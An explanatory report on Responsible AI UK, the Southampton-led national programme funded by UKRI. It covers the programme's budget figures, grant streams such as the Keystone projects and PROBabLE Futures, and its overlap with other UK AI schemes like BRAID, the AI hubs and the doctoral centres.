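# Responsible AI UK and the UKRI funding of artificial intelligence research

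## What Responsible AI UK is and how UKRI pays for it

Responsible AI UK (RAI UK) is a national research programme on the responsible development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). The University of Southampton leads it, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, pays for it through one large grant that began in May 2023. The programme does some research of its own, but a large part of its job is to run competitions and use the grant to fund the winning projects at other universities.

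"Responsible AI" means, roughly, AI developed and used with attention to safety, fairness, accountability and effects on people. Funders use the phrase loosely and often pair it with "trustworthy AI". UKRI's *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, the call for applications that led to RAI UK, includes working out what "responsible" and "trustworthy" mean in different fields among the winner's early tasks.

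### UKRI and the Technology Missions Fund

UKRI is a public body made up of seven research councils, Research England and Innovate UK. Each council covers a group of disciplines and awards most of its grants by competition. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) covers computing and leads on AI, the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) covers subjects such as philosophy and history, and the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) covers the social sciences. Research England gives English universities block grants to spend on research as they see fit. Innovate UK mainly funds companies. UKRI made 6,118 awards worth £3.1 billion in the financial year 2022–23 (UKRI, 2024).

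Responsible AI fits this division badly. For example, a study of facial recognition in criminal trials needs computer scientists and lawyers, who would normally apply to different councils. UKRI conceded in the call that AHRC, ESRC and EPSRC had so far funded the subject piecemeal. EPSRC therefore ran the competition for UKRI as a whole. The University of Cambridge's *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), a notice for its own researchers, lists AHRC, ESRC and Innovate UK as joint funders.

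At least part of the money came from UKRI's Technology Missions Fund, which supports the use of technologies in which the UK is strong to address specific problems. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* gives the fund's size as £250 million for AI, quantum technologies and engineering biology "in the years 2023 to 2025 and beyond", with another £70 million for telecommunications.

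The source of the money limited how RAI UK could spend it. UKRI set budgets of £4 million for the first year and £6 million for the second, and RAI UK could not move money between them. Work in those years could cover any of UKRI's subjects. For the last three years, UKRI planned £5 million a year, primarily for research within EPSRC's remit. The grant seems to start with Technology Missions money and end with EPSRC's own, and RAI UK names both as funders. However, King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* attributes the whole sum to the Technology Missions Fund.

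### The award and the team

Chloe Smith, then the technology secretary, announced the award at London Tech Week on 14 June 2023. The Southampton consortium received £31 million of a £54 million package, according to the UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*. The rest went to 13 projects on net zero (£13 million), two Turing AI fellowships for senior researchers (£8 million) and 42 feasibility studies in businesses (£2 million). The consortium would run large research programmes, bring academics and businesses together, teach skills to the public and to industry, and publish white papers, according to UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*.

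Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, is the chief executive. The University of Southampton names seven partners, which together cover all four nations of the UK: Queen's University Belfast, Swansea, Glasgow, Nottingham, Cambridge, University College London and King's College London. King's College London put its share of the £31 million at £5 million.

UKRI offered a single award, and the terms of the competition favoured people it already funded. It wanted a leadership team with members from its existing AI investments, and warned that applicants without links to several of those investments were unlikely to be competitive. It assessed applications through an expert panel and an interview instead of the usual postal peer review.

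Several of the winning team's leaders came from the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, an earlier UKRI scheme on robots, drones and other systems that act with little human control. *Selected projects*, the web page of Schneiders, a researcher who worked on both programmes, lists the earlier one at £33 million and its central hub at £14,069,722, with funding from UKRI's Strategic Priorities Fund. Southampton, Nottingham and King's ran the hub, and all three are in RAI UK.

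*Vision to Reality* (2024), RAI UK's first annual report, shows that several of its staff came from the hub. Ramchurn had directed the hub. Joel Fischer, the hub's research director, went on to chair RAI UK's research work, and Kate Devlin, the hub's director of advocacy and engagement, became deputy chair for public engagement and policy. RAI UK's head of operations had managed operations at the hub.

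RAI UK also seems to have inherited the hub's practice of making small grants. The hub gave £14,000, for example, to a study of how far laypeople and lawyers rely on legal advice from a language model, and RAI UK's smaller awards look much the same. RAI UK's subject is wider than the hub's. It covers AI of any kind, and a good deal of its portfolio is on generative AI.

### £31 million, £35 million and the end date

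UKRI pays 80% of the "full economic cost" of a research project, which is the university's calculation of the total cost, including overheads and the time of permanent staff. The university pays the rest.

Given this rule, the announced £31 million is probably the full cost of the work, with UKRI paying about £25 million of it, although the press releases present the whole amount as funding. In the call, UKRI offered up to £25 million at 80% of the full cost, which implies a total of £31.25 million. The Cambridge notice lists a total budget of £31.2 million and one award of up to £25 million.

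The later total of £35 million comes from adding £4 million, which UKRI committed from the Technology Missions Fund in May 2024, to the original £31 million. RAI UK has described itself as a £35 million investment since its first annual report. The call had allowed for a possible extra £5 million in the second year, which would have brought the grant to £30 million in cash, or £37.5 million at full cost. If the extra £4 million is cash and the original £31 million is full cost, the £35 million total mixes the two measures. Schneiders lists the grant at £26,768,601, without a source. A cash value between £25 million and £30 million fits all of these figures, but £35 million in cash would exceed the maximum in the call.

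Sources also differ on how long the programme lasts. UKRI said four years in 2024, and King's College London said five. The funding call gave dates of 1 May 2023 to 31 March 2028, a month short of five years, and under the rules at the time UKRI did not allow any spending after the end date.

### How the money reaches projects

UKRI suggested that the winner divide the grant roughly into thirds: one for the leadership team and its own research, one for research that the consortium directs, and one for small competitions and network-building with outsiders. Southampton, which won the grant, therefore also became a funder.

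Under RAI UK's *Terms and Conditions* (2025), the contract for its collaboration grants, EPSRC pays Southampton, which signs a contract with the institution that won the competition. That institution covers 20% of the cost itself, does the work, then claims the other 80% with an invoice, a statement of spending and a report countersigned by every partner. Southampton pays within 30 days, but only once it has received EPSRC's money. If EPSRC does not send enough, Southampton owes nothing, so the winning institution bears the risk of a shortfall. EPSRC's standard grant terms apply to every institution in the chain, and EPSRC can audit the accounts.

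RAI UK's largest awards fund the Keystone projects, which are multi-university collaborations lasting almost four years. RAI UK planned to spend up to £10 million on three to five of these projects. It gave three a total of £10.5 million, with each award close to the £3.5 million limit. Northumbria University leads a project on AI in law enforcement. Queen Mary University of London leads one on the weaknesses of large language models in medical and legal use. The University of Glasgow leads the third, which is building tools that let people without a technical background audit AI systems.

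Two smaller streams opened in July 2023, before the Keystones. Impact Accelerator grants help put existing research into use, and the University of Southampton reported seven of them, worth £1.8 million. International Partnership grants pay for work with research organisations abroad, such as a network with Chile's national AI centre. RAI UK (2023) budgeted £1 million for these partnerships, at £20,000 to £100,000 each.

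UKRI funded the two "satellite" projects from its extra £4 million. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the Digital Good Network received £750,000 for a joint study of how the public can influence AI research and policy. The Productivity Institute received £650,000 to study what would make businesses take up responsible AI. The two grants total £1.4 million, and UKRI described the rest only as support for the satellites and the Keystones.

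RAI UK's own postdoctoral researchers lead cornerstone projects within the programme, on topics that arise during its work. These projects can be very small. Schneiders reports funding of £35,250 for one that gathered artists' views of AI and turned them into an exhibition. Six skills projects began in September 2024 and developed courses and toolkits, including material on generative AI for schools. RAI UK's *Responsible Ai UK Awards over £300,000 to Enterprise Fellows* describes funding for researchers who want to turn their work into a business.

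The most recent stream is among the smallest. In January 2026 RAI UK (2026) announced 11 collaboration grants worth close to £200,000 in total, or about £18,000 each. One team is evaluating software that drafts clinical notes from spoken consultations in two NHS trusts. Another is studying whether AI widens the gender pay gap. RAI UK (2025) offered mainly travel and subsistence costs in its call for these grants. It promised decisions by mid-December and set a fixed end date of 31 March 2026, which left the winners little more than three months for the work.

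The published amounts add up to slightly over £15 million, if the International Partnerships spent their full budget. RAI UK's figure is "over £17 million", which would leave about £2 million for the skills and Cornerstone projects and anything else. It gave that figure in both December 2024 and January 2026, so the figure was probably too low by the later date. £17 million is about half of £35 million, and between 57% and 68% of the £25 million to £30 million that UKRI probably pays in cash. The second share is near the two thirds that UKRI had in mind for research and competitions beyond the core team.

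### PROBabLE Futures, from call to output

The Northumbria project, PROBabLE Futures, is an example of a Keystone award. Before opening the competition for these awards on 30 November 2023, RAI UK held public meetings in London, Belfast, Glasgow and Cardiff and more than 20 roundtables. It drew three research themes from them: organisations and economies, harms and benefits, and law and regulation. UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects* gives the deadlines as 15 December for an expression of interest, 5 January for an answer and 16 February 2024 for a full application.

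RAI UK's leaders and independent members sat on the panel that made the first selection. After peer review, outside experts and UKRI staff joined them for the final choice. RAI UK's existing investigators could not lead a Keystone project or charge their time to one, but they could be co-leads or advisers. Each winner also had to reserve 20% of its money and researchers' time for joint work, to be decided later, with RAI UK and other UKRI projects. For PROBabLE Futures, which was awarded nearly £3.5 million, the reserved money comes to around £700,000.

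Marion Oswald of Northumbria leads the project. RAI UK's *PROBabLE Futures* lists its dates as 1 May 2024 to 31 March 2028, the day the parent grant ends. The project studies facial recognition, predictive tools, language models and network analysis from policing to trial, sentencing and probation. These systems produce probabilities, and the uncertainty tends to get lost when results pass from one part of the justice system to the next. For example, someone later in the process might take a likely match from a facial recognition system for a firm identification. Oswald has said that a miscarriage of justice "is only a matter of time".

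By late 2025 the team had written a Responsible AI Checklist for Policing, collected mock-trial studies from several countries on how uncertain AI evidence affects proceedings, and given evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. In July 2026 it published a paper that tests the checklist against problems from live facial recognition trials. According to RAI UK's newsletter, *RAi Connect* (2026), the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, has adopted the checklist, and it has gone out to UK forces. That is a concrete result for a project a little over halfway through, but the College's adoption does not show whether any force now buys or uses AI differently because of the checklist.

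### What the programme reports about itself

RAI UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports 157 publications, 36 influences on policy, 103 collaborations and partnerships, and 432 engagement activities. These self-reported counts come from August 2025 data in Researchfish, an online system in which grant holders record the results of their own projects, and do not measure effect. "Influence on policy" is an especially broad category in Researchfish. Both a reply to a government consultation and a change in official guidance can count as entries, and the total of 36 does not distinguish between them.

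The report also gives two figures for follow-on funding, meaning money that researchers later won elsewhere. Researchfish had £1.9 million on record, while RAI UK estimates at least £3 million from "other research grants and activities". The estimate may include money not yet entered in Researchfish, or sources that do not count there as research funding. RAI UK does not show how it reached the higher figure, so the £1.9 million is safer to use.

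## What the hubs, doctoral centres, fellowships and other schemes do

RAI UK is one of several national AI schemes that UKRI funds, and most of the others are larger. In December 2022, a few months before RAI UK began, EPSRC (2022) told researchers that it planned to build the skills and methods needed for responsible AI, connect AI researchers across the country, and apply AI to particular challenges, such as those facing society. RAI UK came out of the first of these aims. It also took on some of the second, because UKRI wanted the team that won the funding to link its other AI investments.

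RAI UK counts as dedicated funding because responsible AI is its stated main purpose. Most of the money in the other schemes is mainly for other purposes, such as chemistry or healthcare, and any responsible AI work it funds is embedded in those projects. Embedded work is hard to measure because it seldom has its own budget.

### The nine AI research hubs

In February 2024 EPSRC announced £80 million for nine AI research hubs. A hub is a research centre spread across several universities, with a director, a small management team and postdoctoral researchers. The grants last five years and cannot fund PhD students.

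Three of the hubs work on the mathematics of AI. Oxford leads the Erlangen AI Hub, which applies geometry, topology and probability to AI methods. Lancaster leads ProbAI, which builds probability and measures of uncertainty into AI methods. Bristol leads INFORMED-AI, which studies AI systems spread across many machines.

The other six apply AI to science, engineering and real-world data, as UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations* describes:

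- AIchemy (Liverpool and Imperial College London) combines AI with robotics to discover chemicals.
- APRIL (Edinburgh) makes tools for designing electronics, from new materials to microchips.
- CHAI (Edinburgh) works on cause and effect in healthcare.
- AI4CI (Bristol) uses live data to improve collective decisions, for example in a pandemic.
- The AI Hub in Generative Models (University College London, UCL) builds tools for making generative AI more reliable.
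- The National Edge AI Hub (Newcastle) protects AI that runs close to the source of its data, instead of on a central server, against cyber attacks.

EPSRC ran two competitions for the hubs. It offered up to £60 million for the six applied hubs in UKRI's *Artificial intelligence hubs for real data and for scientific and engineering research*, and up to £20 million for the other three in UKRI's *Mathematical and computational foundations of artificial intelligence*. Both amounts were EPSRC's 80% share of the full cost. They add up to the announced £80 million, so that figure is probably what EPSRC pays, whereas RAI UK's £31 million is probably the full cost. If so, the average hub gets almost £9 million from EPSRC, about a third of what RAI UK gets.

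The hubs also keep most of their money for their own research, whereas RAI UK passes much of its grant to other institutions. An applied hub could ask for a flexible fund of up to £1 million to bring in new partners or work with small businesses.

EPSRC asked for little on responsible AI in either competition. The hubs had to "embed principles of responsible innovation" in their work and consider bias, privacy, security and ethics "where appropriate". Responsible innovation, which EPSRC promotes in every field, means thinking about the possible social and ethical effects of research while doing it. In the call that led to RAI UK, UKRI described responsible research and innovation as checks and controls on research in any discipline, and wanted RAI UK's subject kept separate from it. A chemistry hub could therefore meet the requirement without doing any research on responsible AI. EPSRC required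 every hub to fund a member of staff to lead on equality, diversity and inclusion, but not one to lead on responsible innovation.

Some of the hubs, most clearly CHAI, work on responsible AI anyway because their subject leads them to it. Most machine learning finds patterns in data without working out what causes them, which is dangerous in medicine. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the records will show that people on the drug die more often, and a model that learns only this pattern could recommend against a drug that works. CHAI is developing methods to separate cause from correlation in health data. According to Erlangen AI Hub's *EPSRC AI hubs*, CHAI also wants the resulting systems to be fully explainable, so that someone can check the reasons for a prediction. Both aims belong to responsible AI on almost any definition, but EPSRC funds them as healthcare research.

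INFORMED-AI has a narrower connection. It uses information theory, the mathematics of how much information a signal can carry and how reliably, to find the limits of AI systems that run across many machines. UKRI says these systems should be "effective, resilient and trustworthy", where "trustworthy" seems to mean mostly that a system keeps working under difficult conditions and protects private data. PROBabLE Futures, RAI UK's project on AI in law enforcement, also studies uncertain and unreliable systems, but it examines what happens to a defendant when a court relies on one.

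### The doctoral centres

A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) pays for PhD students, who join in yearly groups and train together on one theme. In October 2023 UKRI announced £117 million for 12 CDTs in AI at 16 universities. Businesses and other partners contributed another £110 million in cash or in kind. For these centres, UKRI covers the full cost of its share instead of the usual 80%.

UKRI wanted each centre to admit at least ten students a year to four-year doctorates, for five years starting in 2024–25. If every centre does so, the scheme will train at least 600 people. The last should finish around 2032, four years after RAI UK's grant ends.

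The previous round of centres, which opened in 2019, had less public money and more students. Times Higher Education reported 16 centres for 1,000 students, with £100 million from UKRI, £78 million from industry and £23 million from universities.

For the 2023 round, "responsible and trustworthy AI" was one of seven priority areas that applicants could choose. Going by their titles, two of the 12 centres are plainly built around it:

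- York's centre is on the lifelong safety assurance of autonomous systems, which means showing that a robot or vehicle is safe and stays safe in use.
- One of Edinburgh's two centres is on responsible and trustworthy natural language processing, the field that includes chatbots and translation.

Three more centres are borderline. Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh run a centre on "dependable and deployable" AI for robots, Northumbria has one on citizen-centred AI, and Surrey and Royal Holloway have one on inclusion in digital media. Dependability and inclusion are common themes in responsible AI, but a student in one of these centres could also spend four years on robot engineering or media technology.

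The remaining seven centres have other themes. Imperial's covers digital healthcare, and Edinburgh's second centre covers biomedical innovation. Lincoln leads one on farming and food with Aberdeen, Strathclyde and Queen's University Belfast. Oxford's is on the environment. Southampton leads RAI UK, but its centre is on sustainability. Manchester and Cambridge share a centre on decision-making in complex systems, and Bristol's is on "practice-oriented" AI.

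UKRI set stricter requirements for the CDTs than EPSRC did for the hubs. Every student must receive training in responsible innovation, including issues specific to their own project. UKRI also told the centres to examine the legal, ethical and economic consequences of AI in their field. It did not say how much of a four-year doctorate this should take. Even a short course would reach several hundred future AI researchers, most of whom will write theses on other subjects.

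### The Turing AI fellowships

Fellowships fund individual researchers and their teams. The Turing AI fellowships began as a £46 million scheme under the AI Sector Deal, an agreement between the government and industry. The UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* lists 30 fellows. Five came from a first programme that the Alan Turing Institute ran in 2019. Another 15 hold Acceleration Fellowships, which are five-year awards for mid-career researchers.

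The last ten are World-Leading Researcher Fellows, who are established researchers. The original budget paid for five in 2021, and a further £20 million paid for five more in 2023 and 2024. In the final round, UKRI's *Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowships* offered £3 million to £5 million per fellowship.

Six of the 30 fellows have "safe", "responsible" or "trustworthy" in their project title or listed research areas. Adrian Weller's fellowship at Cambridge is called "Trustworthy Machine Learning" and covers fairness and explainability. Alison Noble's fellowship at Oxford has trustworthy AI among its listed research areas, but the project is about ultrasound imaging. The government expects every World-Leading Researcher Fellow to engage with AI ethics, whatever their subject.

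In November 2026 UKRI (2026) announced 20 new fellows under two new schemes, with more than £39 million in funding. Seventeen hold Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships, which are for established researchers from outside core AI who want to use AI in their own field. These fellowships last up to three years, according to the University of Bath's *Demand management in place for Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships*, and applicants could ask for between £500,000 and £2,187,500.

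The other three hold Global Fellowships, which bring AI researchers to the UK from abroad. UKRI offered up to £4.5 million per fellowship for up to five years. Only people who had been based outside the UK for at least two years were eligible. EPSRC had been willing to fund five fellowships, according to the University of Cambridge's *EPSRC Turing AI Global Fellowships*, and required all of them to advance AI itself. If the three winners received the maximum, the Pioneers would get an average of about £1.5 million.

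The new fellowships cover a wide range of subjects. Neil Cummins, at the London School of Economics, will use AI to read more than a million handwritten wills. Jocelyn Monroe, at Oxford, will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy AI for detecting extremely rare events. A dark matter detector records vast numbers of ordinary events and perhaps no real signal. A program that labelled every event as ordinary would almost always be right but would miss any real signal, so the physicists can't decide when to trust a program only by how often it is right.

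Doctors face a similar difficulty when they screen for a rare disease, so Monroe's methods may well be useful outside physics. A count of dedicated awards would still miss the project. Searching for words such as "safety" can also pick up awards that are not about the safety of AI. For example, Thiago Sogo Bezerra's fellowship at King's College London could improve nuclear safety by using AI to measure neutrinos from reactors.

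### Research labs, the Alan Turing Institute and BridgeAI

In June 2026 UKRI announced two Fundamental AI Research Labs. UCL leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab, which will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab, which will look for new ways for AI to learn without vast central computing power. The labs will share up to £60 million over six years, and the UK government has promised them computing power worth tens of millions of pounds more (*UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*).

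EPSRC had planned to fund one lab with £40 million. It instead funded two with a total of up to £60 million, which would give each up to £30 million if split equally. Each lab starts with around £8 million, and UKRI made the rest depend on an assessment in autumn 2026. The starting sum matches the terms in the University of Cambridge's *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, under which EPSRC would pay 80% of a research grant of up to £7.5 million and all of a £1.9 million grant for doctoral training.

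The labs mainly aim to make AI cheaper and reduce dependence on large technology companies. Responsible AI is at most a side benefit. David Barber, who leads SOFAIR, wants to fix the inaccurate answers that current systems give, and Jakob Foerster, who leads BOLD, wants AI that is "better aligned with human needs". SES's *£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research* lists six priorities in UKRI's AI strategy. One is responsible and trustworthy AI, but the labs fit better under another, technology development.

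The Alan Turing Institute is the national institute for AI and data science. UKRI supports it with a core grant, which pays for the institution as a whole. UKRI's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced* describes five years of funding with three main areas: health, the environment, and defence and security. Some of the institute's best-known work is on responsible AI. It produced national guidance with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, on how organisations should explain decisions made with AI.

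The Alan Turing Institute may do less of this work in future. A UKRI review published in April 2026 found that the institute's value for money and fit with national strategy were "not yet satisfactory". Its main recommendation was a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core (UKRI, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*). The institute has since made "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). A security mission leaves room for research on whether AI systems are robust, but less obviously for research on fairness or workers' rights. If the institute drops those subjects, researchers who work on them will depend more on RAI UK and similar programmes.

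BridgeAI offers funding and expert help to companies in farming and food, construction, transport and the creative industries, so that more of them take up AI. Innovate UK launched it in April 2023 with £100 million, partly from the Technology Missions Fund, as Digital Catapult's *Innovate UK launches £100 Million AI fund for UK business* (2023) reported.

Innovate UK Business Connect's *BridgeAI* says the programme "drives the adoption of responsible AI", but the emphasis is on adoption. In one competition, Innovate UK's *AI solutions to develop AI competencies in key sectors*, companies could apply for a share of £2 million to build "responsible and ethical" AI tools for teaching staff about AI. Here, "responsible" describes how the companies should build the tools.

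### The systemic safety grants

Of these schemes, the systemic safety grants are the most similar to RAI UK's own competitions. They come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and EPSRC and Innovate UK helped run them. "Systemic" refers to the places where people use AI, such as hospitals and banks. A project might study what happens when a hospital relies on a model that fails, instead of testing the model by itself.

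The first phase of the research programme opened in October 2024 with £4 million of a planned £8.5 million, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. More than 300 teams applied. EPSRC and Innovate UK led the assessment. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, which an expert panel then judged. The AI Security Institute made the final choice, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*, and picked 20 projects worth up to £200,000 each over 12 months.

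Several of the projects would have suited RAI UK equally well. Ulster University is studying AI agents in judicial decisions, Queen Mary University of London is studying how workplaces can guard against AI risks, and a Nottingham project covers how to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them. The main differences are that the largest of these grants is about a seventeenth of a Keystone award, and that a government body chose the winners, whereas university researchers lead RAI UK.

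EPSRC has also put £9 million into research partnerships with the United States. UKRI says they cover both safer, more trustworthy AI and AI for science, but does not say how the money is divided between the two.

### The schemes side by side

The amounts below are those funders announced, except where noted in the table. Some are cash and some may be full cost, so small differences between them mean little.

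| Scheme | What the money buys | Amount | Length | Place of responsible AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAI UK | A leadership team, its research, and grants to other institutions | £31 million, later £35 million (probably £25–30 million in cash) | May 2023 to March 2028 | Main purpose |
| AI research hubs | Nine multi-university research teams | £80 million | 5 years | Embedded in some hubs; ethics "where appropriate" in all |
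| AI CDTs (2023 round) | At least 600 PhD places, if every centre meets the minimum | £117 million | Five yearly intakes, four years each | Main theme of two centres, arguably five; some training in all |
| Turing AI fellowships, 2019–2024 | 30 researchers and their teams | £46 million, plus £20 million | Up to 5 years for most | Named in six projects |
| Turing AI fellowships, 2026 | 20 researchers and their teams | More than £39 million | Up to 3 years (Pioneer) or 5 (Global) | Embedded in at least one project |
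| Fundamental AI Research Labs | Two university-led labs | Up to £60 million | 6 years | Side benefit |
| Alan Turing Institute | A national institute | £100 million | 5 years | One strand of its work, perhaps shrinking |
| BridgeAI | Funding and advice for businesses | £100 million | From April 2023 | A condition on how companies adopt AI |
| Systemic safety grants | 20 small research projects | £4 million in the first phase | 12 months | Main purpose |

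## Where the programmes overlap and how they are coordinated

Like RAI UK, Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID) is a national UKRI programme with responsible AI as its main purpose. AHRC funds it to bring arts and humanities researchers into the subject. Both programmes run competitions for outside researchers, look at AI in settings such as schools and policing, and try to influence companies and government. If UKRI is paying twice for the same work, it is most likely doing so through these two programmes.

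### BRAID

Ewa Luger and Shannon Vallor direct BRAID from the University of Edinburgh. Their partners are the BBC's research department and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. The programme began in October 2022, seven months before RAI UK, according to UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)*.

In its call for a director, UKRI initially offered £3.5 million over three years for the AHRC programme. Design Informatics, a research institute at Edinburgh, now describes the programme in *BRAID* as a six-year investment of £15.9 million. That is about half of RAI UK's original £31 million, or nearly two thirds of RAI UK's probable cash value if the £15.9 million is also cash. Design Informatics gives 2028 as the end date, but UKRI more recently gave May 2029.

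BRAID's ten scoping studies cost £2.2 million in total and ran for six months from February 2024. Researchers used them to work out what responsible AI would mean in fields such as education, policing and the creative industries.

BRAID's fellows are arts and humanities researchers who each work with an outside organisation on a problem it has with AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures* put the first round at £2.4 million. Edinburgh Innovations, the university's commercialisation service, counted 17 fellows, an average of about £140,000 each. A partnership with the British Academy added seven more fellowships, according to the university's *Edinburgh academics help expand responsible AI fellowship programme in UK Government*. UKRI now counts 25 fellows, whose partners include Microsoft, the BBC and Ofsted, the schools inspectorate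 for England.

Each demonstrator project lasts three years and tries out a change in practice in one setting. UKRI announced three of them in February 2025, on live music, the arts and the environmental governance of AI. In the same year BRAID funded seven projects with American researchers and commissioned seven artworks for the Edinburgh festivals.

BRAID is still taking on new work. In *BRAID to launch new funding calls on Thursday 3 September*, Pirie (2026) announced another round of research fellowships, commissions for a showcase in summer 2027, and a challenge to make Edinburgh's festivals more accessible to deaf people.

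### What RAI UK and BRAID both fund

The arts projects come closest to duplication. BRAID showed its seven artworks in Edinburgh in August 2025, and RAI UK (2025) planned an exhibition in Nottingham for that autumn from its project on artists' views of AI. Their aims were also similar. The Nottingham team wanted to get past both utopian and dystopian stories about AI, and BRAID wants public conversations about good uses of AI as well as harms. But RAI UK's project was so small that even complete duplication would have wasted very little.

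Both programmes also fund work on music. Nick Bryan-Kinns, at the University of the Arts London, led an RAI UK project on AI music generators, which tend to favour Western traditions. His team promoted models that need little training data and funded three small artistic projects in neglected genres. The project has a different purpose from a demonstrator on live music, but the same musicians and technology companies might well be interested in both.

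The two programmes' work in schools looks more like two stages of one project. DDI's *The University of Edinburgh Takes the Lead in Responsible AI Integration* describes a BRAID-funded study in which Edinburgh researchers asked young people what generative AI could look like in secondary education. The BRAID scoping studies were due to finish in the summer of 2024, and RAI UK's skills projects began that September. In one of these projects, Judy Robertson, also at Edinburgh, wrote teaching materials with six teachers, and her team posted a handbook to every secondary school in Scotland. Consulting pupils before writing materials makes sense, but it is not clear that anyone planned it that way.

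BRAID's scoping studies also covered policing, but the overlap within RAI UK is more awkward. Babak Akhgar's team at Sheffield Hallam University drew up 12 principles of accountability for police use of AI, with step-by-step guidance and an assessment tool. PROBabLE Futures has its own checklist for police. A force considering buying facial recognition software could reasonably ask which to use.

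Several programmes also serve small businesses. BRAID offers them a course on responsible AI, RAI UK has funded a project on generative AI for small firms in the UK and Africa, and Innovate UK advises companies through BridgeAI. RAI UK's skills team found a lot of training on offer but no accepted standard for it, so it brought together 21 people from 13 universities to work out what makes a course good.

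The largest awards overlap much less. BRAID's whole first round of fellowships cost less than one Keystone project. RAI UK supports more than 150 researchers, including engineers, computer scientists, lawyers, criminologists, economists and medical researchers, and it funds work on defence and transport. It also helps researchers start companies, which UKRI does not list among BRAID's activities. BRAID has a regular scheme in which humanities researchers work with outside organisations, and RAI UK has no equivalent.

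BRAID and RAI UK have different leaders, and Edinburgh, which leads BRAID, is not one of the eight universities that lead RAI UK. The Ada Lovelace Institute is a partner in both BRAID and RAI UK's satellite project on public voices.

### Overlap with the hubs and doctoral centres

The programmes overlap most in health. UKRI funds the CHAI hub and two doctoral centres in this field, and RAI UK has a Keystone project on language models and several smaller projects in it.

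Most of RAI UK's other health work is about what happens when the NHS adopts AI. It has set up a network of "AI champions" in the health service and planned a 2026 pilot with an integrated care system, one of the regional partnerships that plan NHS services. CHAI's researchers, by contrast, develop the prediction methods, and a hospital would need both kinds of work.

RAI UK's enterprise fellowships do not always follow this division, because some of them fund applied AI. Zoe Kourtzi is using one to develop a tool that predicts dementia early, and David Elizondo is using another to automate the detection of damaged bananas. CHAI could plausibly have supported the first, and the second would suit the doctoral centre on farming and food. Responsible AI was one of five criteria on which RAI UK judged applicants, alongside innovation, commercial credibility, ambition and feasibility.

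The doctoral centres mostly fund different work from RAI UK, even on the same subject. The University of York lists £8.05 million from EPSRC, running until September 2032, to fund doctorates at its centre on the safety of autonomous systems. RAI UK's third enterprise fellow, Lars Kunze, has funding to develop a product, software that analyses data from "black box" recorders in autonomous systems to explain accidents and anticipate new ones. York's students could study the same problem for their doctorates.

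Overlap between programmes can help when one university hosts them. Northumbria University leads PROBabLE Futures and a doctoral centre on citizen-centred AI. In May 2025 it also opened a Centre for Responsible AI, with Marion Oswald of PROBabLE Futures as academic lead. Doctoral students there can learn from PROBabLE Futures, which already works with the police.

### The complaint about fragmentation

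UKRI and others inside the system have been fairly open about the problem. The organisers of the UK AI Research Symposium (UKAIRS), who include RAI UK, wrote in their *Call for contributions* that UKRI-funded researchers often work on overlapping problems but have few chances to meet. They listed RAI UK and BRAID among more than £300 million of investments, but did not call any two of them duplicates. The organisers had a reason to stress the problem, because they were promoting an event meant to solve it.

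UKRI's announcements give some idea of how crowded the field is. In February 2024 UKRI announced the hubs and AHRC's scoping studies in one package, and separately announced £19 million for 21 projects on trustworthy and responsible AI.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many regulators deal with AI harms but no single body coordinates them. This does not show that research also needs a single coordinator, because gaps between regulators leave people without redress, while two research teams working on the same question may check each other's answers.

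One good reason to have several funders is that the councils know different disciplines. RAI UK's money was due to go mainly to EPSRC's subjects from 2025, so philosophers and historians would have had a weaker claim on it, but BRAID gives them another place to apply.

Separate panels are also less likely to make the same mistakes. RAI UK's leaders helped choose the Keystone projects, and the AI Security Institute made the final choice of the systemic safety grants. An idea that university researchers find too practical, or that a security body finds irrelevant, can still be considered by another programme. However, each programme needs its own directors, competitions and events.

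A third argument is that responsible AI belongs in the projects where people build or use AI, since a separate programme may arrive too late to change a design. It is doubtful that this integration happens in practice. Chen, Acur and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping responsible innovation through AI*, examined 3,287 UKRI-funded social science projects related to AI and found that attention to privacy, fairness, transparency and similar concerns was growing but uneven across projects. If social scientists, who often study such questions, attend to them unevenly, it seems unwise to rely on chemists and engineers to do so unprompted. The finding supports keeping some dedicated funding. It also suggests that several years of RAI UK and BRAID have not been enough to make responsible AI routine elsewhere.

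### The UK AI Research Symposium

The grant summary, in the University of Southampton's *AI UK*, commits the RAI UK team to coordinating the country's AI research networks and programmes, including the hubs, the doctoral centres and the Alan Turing Institute. But EPSRC funds the hubs and doctoral centres directly, so RAI UK has no obvious way to make them change their plans. It has to persuade them, mostly by offering activities they want to join. For example, its start-up training in September 2025 was open to any UKRI-funded researcher with a commercial idea for responsible AI.

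The largest of these efforts is the UK AI Research Symposium (UKAIRS). RAI UK organised the first one with two of the hubs, AI4CI and the National Edge AI Hub, at Northumbria University on 8 and 9 September 2025. RAI UK said that 340 people from 59 institutions attended and that the event brought UKRI-funded AI researchers together for the first time. UKAIRS's *UK Research and Innovation Partners Deliver UK AI Research Symposium* (2025) puts attendance at 350. Participants presented more than 50 papers and 100 posters.

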